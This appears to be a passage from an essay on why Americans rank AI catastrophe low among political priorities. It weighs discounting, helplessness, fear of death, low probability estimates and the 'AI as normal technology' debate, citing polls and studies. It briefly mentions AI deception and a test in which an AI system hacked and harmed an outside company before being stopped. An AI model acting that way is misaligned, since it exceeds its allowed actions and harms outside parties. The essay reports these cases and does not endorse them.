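Neither experiment was about AI risk, so it is unclear which result applies better to it. AI gets a lot of news coverage, as science funding did, which might make attitudes hard to change. But most people have probably thought little about specific measures such as independent safety tests, so their views on those could be as easy to change as views on satellite security. A well-made story might also persuade people whether or not the danger is real. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that someone could use their system to make an invented risk feel close.

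## What else could explain the low priority?

People could rank AI catastrophe low without feeling that it is distant. They may give less weight to anything in the future, feel helpless, or avoid thinking about death. They may also have considered the risk and sensibly decided that other problems matter more.

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. About 31% disagreed, and the organisation's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts their explanations into themes. An explanation could fit more than one theme.

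| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

About 7% of the whole sample said that AI is not yet a threat, the only answer that is clearly about distance in time. Some people who put other problems first also called those problems more urgent. One person recalled writing a paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity and pointed out that everyone was still here 39 years later, which shows doubt about the forecasters rather than a feeling of distance.

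These people rejected the statement, so they may differ from voters who accept the danger but don't list it as a priority. People also don't always know why they hold a view.

### Discounting the future

Economists usually discount future harms and benefits exponentially, so each year of delay reduces their remaining weight by the same percentage. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm *t* years away keeps 1/1.03^*t* of its weight.

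People's choices often fit hyperbolic discounting better. Its usual formula weights an outcome *t* years away by 1/(1 + *kt*), where a larger *k* means more impatience. If *k* is 0.1, the first year of delay removes 9% of the weight, but the fifty-first removes less than 2% of what is left.

| Delay | Exponential, 3% a year | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 89% | 71% |
| 10 years | 74% | 50% |
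| 50 years | 23% | 17% |
| 100 years | 5% | 9% |

Hyperbolic discounting can make people change their minds as a date approaches. Someone may prefer £100 today to £110 next month, but prefer £110 in thirteen months to £100 in twelve. In the same way, a voter might support a costly limit on AI that starts in five years, then want to postpone it when the time comes.

Neither formula can explain much of people's indifference to a catastrophe they expect soon. To give a harm ten years away only 1% of the weight of the same harm today, a person would have to discount by about 58% a year, and nobody who discounted at that rate would pay into a pension. Discounting matters more for people who expect a catastrophe in 2080, even if they expect AGI soon.

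Menon and Zhang's job-loss experiment is also evidence against discounting as an explanation. Someone in March 2024 who discounted the future at 3% a year would have given 84% of full weight to job losses in 2030 and only 35% to losses in 2060, yet the 2030 forecast generally didn't worry participants more. If participants found the earlier date less believable, that could have hidden an effect of discounting.

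A better reason to put off work on a remote danger is that early efforts may be wasted. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid AI progress, accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent. But it argues that some early steps are still worthwhile, and gives antibiotic resistance as an example of a problem people now wish earlier generations had tackled.

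Discounting depends only on delay. If it explains the low priority, people who discount money steeply should rank AI catastrophe lower than others who expect it at the same date. It should also not matter whether the victims are strangers or the reader's family, whereas the distance explanation predicts that this would matter.

### Worried but helpless

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to frightening messages. In this model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial, but if it frightens them, they consider whether they can do anything about it.

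How people respond to a frightening threat depends on their efficacy beliefs, meaning whether they think an action is within reach and would make a difference. A smoker who trusts nicotine patches and thinks she can stick with them will probably try to quit. If she doubts either, Witte's model predicts that she will try to control her fear instead of the danger, perhaps by denying that smoking will harm her or by avoiding the subject.

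Witte built on protection motivation theory, which also holds that people rarely protect themselves unless they think they can succeed. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026), which applies the theory to students checking AI output, cites several studies in which people's confidence in their own ability was among the strongest predictors of whether they intended to act.

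A smoker who fears cancer can try a nicotine patch, but someone who fears an AI catastrophe has no comparable way to reduce the danger and may avoid the subject instead. She might still tell a pollster that she was concerned, which someone who denied the danger wouldn't do. Avoidance would therefore produce the pattern in the polls, where many people say they are concerned when asked but few raise the subject themselves.

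Americans feel they have little power over AI. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* found that a majority think they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Futurism reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in which 67% expected AI to have consequences beyond our control.

However, they also think the government could do more. In a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

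People may give AI catastrophe a low priority because they don't believe an ordinary person can make the government act. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But few thought either party was better at handling AI. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI can't do much about it by choosing between them, so she has a reason to decide her vote on rent or healthcare. None of these polls asked whether people believe their own actions could reduce the risk of catastrophe, which is the belief that matters most here.

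### Does hope lead to action?

Climate research offers a rough test, because hope about acting is closely related to efficacy beliefs. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) combined 46 studies of hope and climate engagement, including personal behaviour and support for policy.

The correlation between hope and engagement depended strongly on the kind of hope. It was 0.40 for hope people felt when they thought about actions they could take, alone or with others, but only 0.13 for hope about climate change in general. It was −0.40 for hope that came from thinking climate change wasn't a serious problem, so people with more of that hope tended to do less.

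Hope about acting is therefore associated with 16% of the variation in engagement, compared with 6% for psychological distance in the meta-analysis by Langlais and colleagues. But all the purely correlational studies measured hope and engagement at the same time, and people who already campaign or cut their emissions may feel hopeful because they are acting.

Attempts to create hope had much smaller effects:

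| Type of message or experience | Tests | Effect on engagement (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 33 | 0.08 |
| Society can tackle climate change | 12 | 0.05 |
| You can make a difference | 2 | 0.18 |
| A long experience, such as a training programme | 2 | 0.49 |

Messages about personal influence had a promising effect, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. One such message, which would be easy to adapt for AI, told people that a government agency was likely to take citizens' views into account. The long experiences did best, but they were probably the two experimental studies that had no control group. Once the researchers removed one outlier, messages that raised hope more didn't raise engagement more.

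People who feel hopeful about climate change tend to do more about it, but making people more hopeful in an experiment barely changes what they do (an effect of 0.08). Psychological distance shows the same pattern, with an effect of about 0.06 for making climate change feel closer.

Unlike the distance explanation, Witte's model predicts that bringing a danger closer can backfire if people see no remedy. Researchers could give everyone the same account of an AI catastrophe and tell half of them about a bill that Congress will vote on next month, with evidence that calls from constituents have changed similar votes. If helplessness is the problem, that half should give AI a higher priority than the other half, even though the catastrophe feels no closer to them. Schofield and Pavelchak's survey about *The Day After* doesn't fit the model well, because people felt more helpless after the film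 but also more willing to act.

### Avoiding thoughts of death

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messages about extinction fail partly because they remind people that they will die. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death causes deep anxiety and that people protect themselves by clinging to their self-esteem and their culture's worldview. On this account, a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention but then leads them to dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people who work on AI safety are unusual because they can engage with such warnings.

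A 2010 meta-analysis seemed to give the theory strong support, finding that reminders of death had a large average effect of 0.82. But a project called Many Labs 4 later repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in which people who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for someone who praised the United States over someone who criticised it. Across 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, the average effect was only 0.07 (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

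A common reply to a failed replication is that the new team lacked the skill to run the experiment properly. Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* tested this idea by comparing a procedure developed with the original authors against procedures that other researchers designed themselves. Neither reproduced the effect.

Defenders of the theory objected that the analysis included laboratories with too few participants. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis that used many different rules for including data and different starting assumptions. Most versions gave evidence against the effect. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports that a separate team also failed to find the effect when it tested patriotism in 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans.

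The dispute isn't over. One psychologist who has argued against terror management theory for more than thirty years says his own laboratory has reproduced the effect over a dozen times. *Registered Replication Report*, a study of 3,447 people by 22 laboratories in 11 countries, also supports part of the theory. It confirmed that researchers can prompt thoughts of death, especially when they measure those thoughts straight away. The further claim that people then defend their view of the world looks doubtful.

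Even if that claim were true, a person who becomes more patriotic after thinking about death needn't dismiss a warning about AI. Most of the evidence on AI itself suggests that people don't dismiss such warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues expect people to reject the slogan that is the title of Nate Soares's book, yet his Harvard audience became more worried about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that they also became more confident in their estimates, and that people who raised their estimates more tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29). That audience may have been less defensive than most people, but the participants in the Zurich experiments hadn't chosen the topic, and headlines about extinction didn't make them dismiss it either.

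Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and messages about them did fairly well in Trippenbach and colleagues' own test.

A better test would compare two stories of AI catastrophe set on the same date, one in which AI kills everyone and one in which everyone survives but humans permanently lose control. If people avoid thoughts of death, they should dismiss the first story more readily than the second. The distance explanation predicts no such difference if both stories feel equally close.

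### Low probability, divided experts and trust in specialists

People may also rank AI catastrophe low because they think it very unlikely. In an earlier survey of Americans, the most common estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was about 1%, although the median was around 15%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reasonably give priority to a problem that is already hurting her family.

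If this were the main explanation, people who think extinction is more likely should give AI a much higher priority, but in The Argument's survey they gave it only a slightly higher one.

Expert disagreement could also contribute to the low priority. In September 2026, several Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill billions of people. The next day, the computer scientist Cal Newport replied that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible (Newport, 2026, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*). Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that the language of superintelligence misdirects public concern. But Williams (2026) points out in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take imminent superintelligence seriously.

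A voter has no easy way to tell who is right, but that doesn't justify acting as if the risk were zero. If she thinks 20% and zero are equally likely to be the right estimate, her own estimate should be 10%.

People might instead leave the matter to specialists. Few name aviation safety as the country's most important problem, since they expect regulators and engineers to deal with it. Support for independent AI safety standards fits this explanation, though most Americans don't trust the leaders of AI companies and think the government has done too little. If people are delegating, they should rank AI higher when they learn that no competent body is in charge, even if the danger seems no nearer or more likely.

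### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail for giving catastrophe a lower priority. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

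One argument is based on the difference between what AI can do and how people use it. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factories first had to change their layouts and working practices. Similarly, about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Faster progress in laboratories wouldn't by itself remove these delays.

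Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption would also provide protection, because organisations won't give a system control over anything important until it has proved reliable in less risky work. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, for example, would never be put in charge of a factory. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can test for, using other AI systems to help detect it.

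"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its makers' intentions with disastrous results, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. It compares this to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. If AI is a normal technology, the essay argues, inequality, job losses and mass surveillance are far more important. Many Americans have similar priorities, though probably few of them got these from the essay.

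AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace. AI companies can use a new model in their own research immediately, while hospitals may take years to approve it. *AI is not normal technology* adds that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

The Hugging Face hack partly supports both sides. It happened during a test, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to discover bad behaviour. But the system harmed an outside company before anyone stopped it, so testing didn't contain the problem.

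### Does a small chance of extinction outweigh everyday problems?

People who want AI catastrophe to rank higher often argue that even a small chance of extinction matters more than many familiar problems, because extinction would be so bad. About 340 million people live in the United States, and roughly 40,000 die on its roads each year. A 0.1% chance of extinction over the next decade would mean 340,000 expected American deaths, close to the 400,000 expected on the roads in that time. A 1% chance would mean 3.4 million. Counting people in other countries or future generations would increase these figures enormously.

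The argument depends on the probability, however. If the chance were one in 100,000, the expected number of American deaths would be 3,400, about as many as die on the roads in a month. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that nobody can estimate the probability well enough for this kind of calculation. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been millions of them, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more.

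AI Futures Project answers that forecasts of nuclear war have the same weakness, and that being very unsure about a danger is no reason to act as though one were safe. Two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the annual risk of dying in a nuclear war, but few people think governments should ignore that risk. AI Futures Project also compares the dismissal of speculative risks with the early weeks of COVID-19, when some people thought a global pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for.

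This is a good objection to ignoring the risk, but it doesn't show which policies would help. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave society more fragile. They prefer measures that would help in any case, such as protecting infrastructure and whistleblowers and requiring companies to report failures. The AI Futures Project supports several of the same measures. A voter can therefore think the risk is serious and still doubt that a particular sacrifice would reduce it.

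### Is low salience a mistake?

Whether low salience is an error depends on the standard, and one standard is consistency with a person's own beliefs. A mother seems inconsistent if she thinks AI will probably kill her children and that politicians could prevent it, yet cares more about petrol prices. But naming petrol prices to Gallup doesn't prove she is inconsistent, because Gallup's question is about today's problems. She may think AI is the greatest danger of the next decade and still be answering truthfully.

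Another standard is whether the public's priorities match the size of the risk. Nobody can apply it with much confidence while informed people disagree so widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe. Those who put it at 10% will think the public is making a terrible mistake, while those who put it near zero will think the low priority is about right.

Trippenbach and colleagues judge salience by its consequences. They cite research showing that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions largely determine policy, and they expect technology lobbyists to benefit. By this standard, low salience can do harm even if no individual has reasoned badly, since one voter's attention makes almost no difference but that of millions might. Critics of drastic restrictions could accept the same account of politics and welcome low salience, because they fear what an alarmed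 public might demand.
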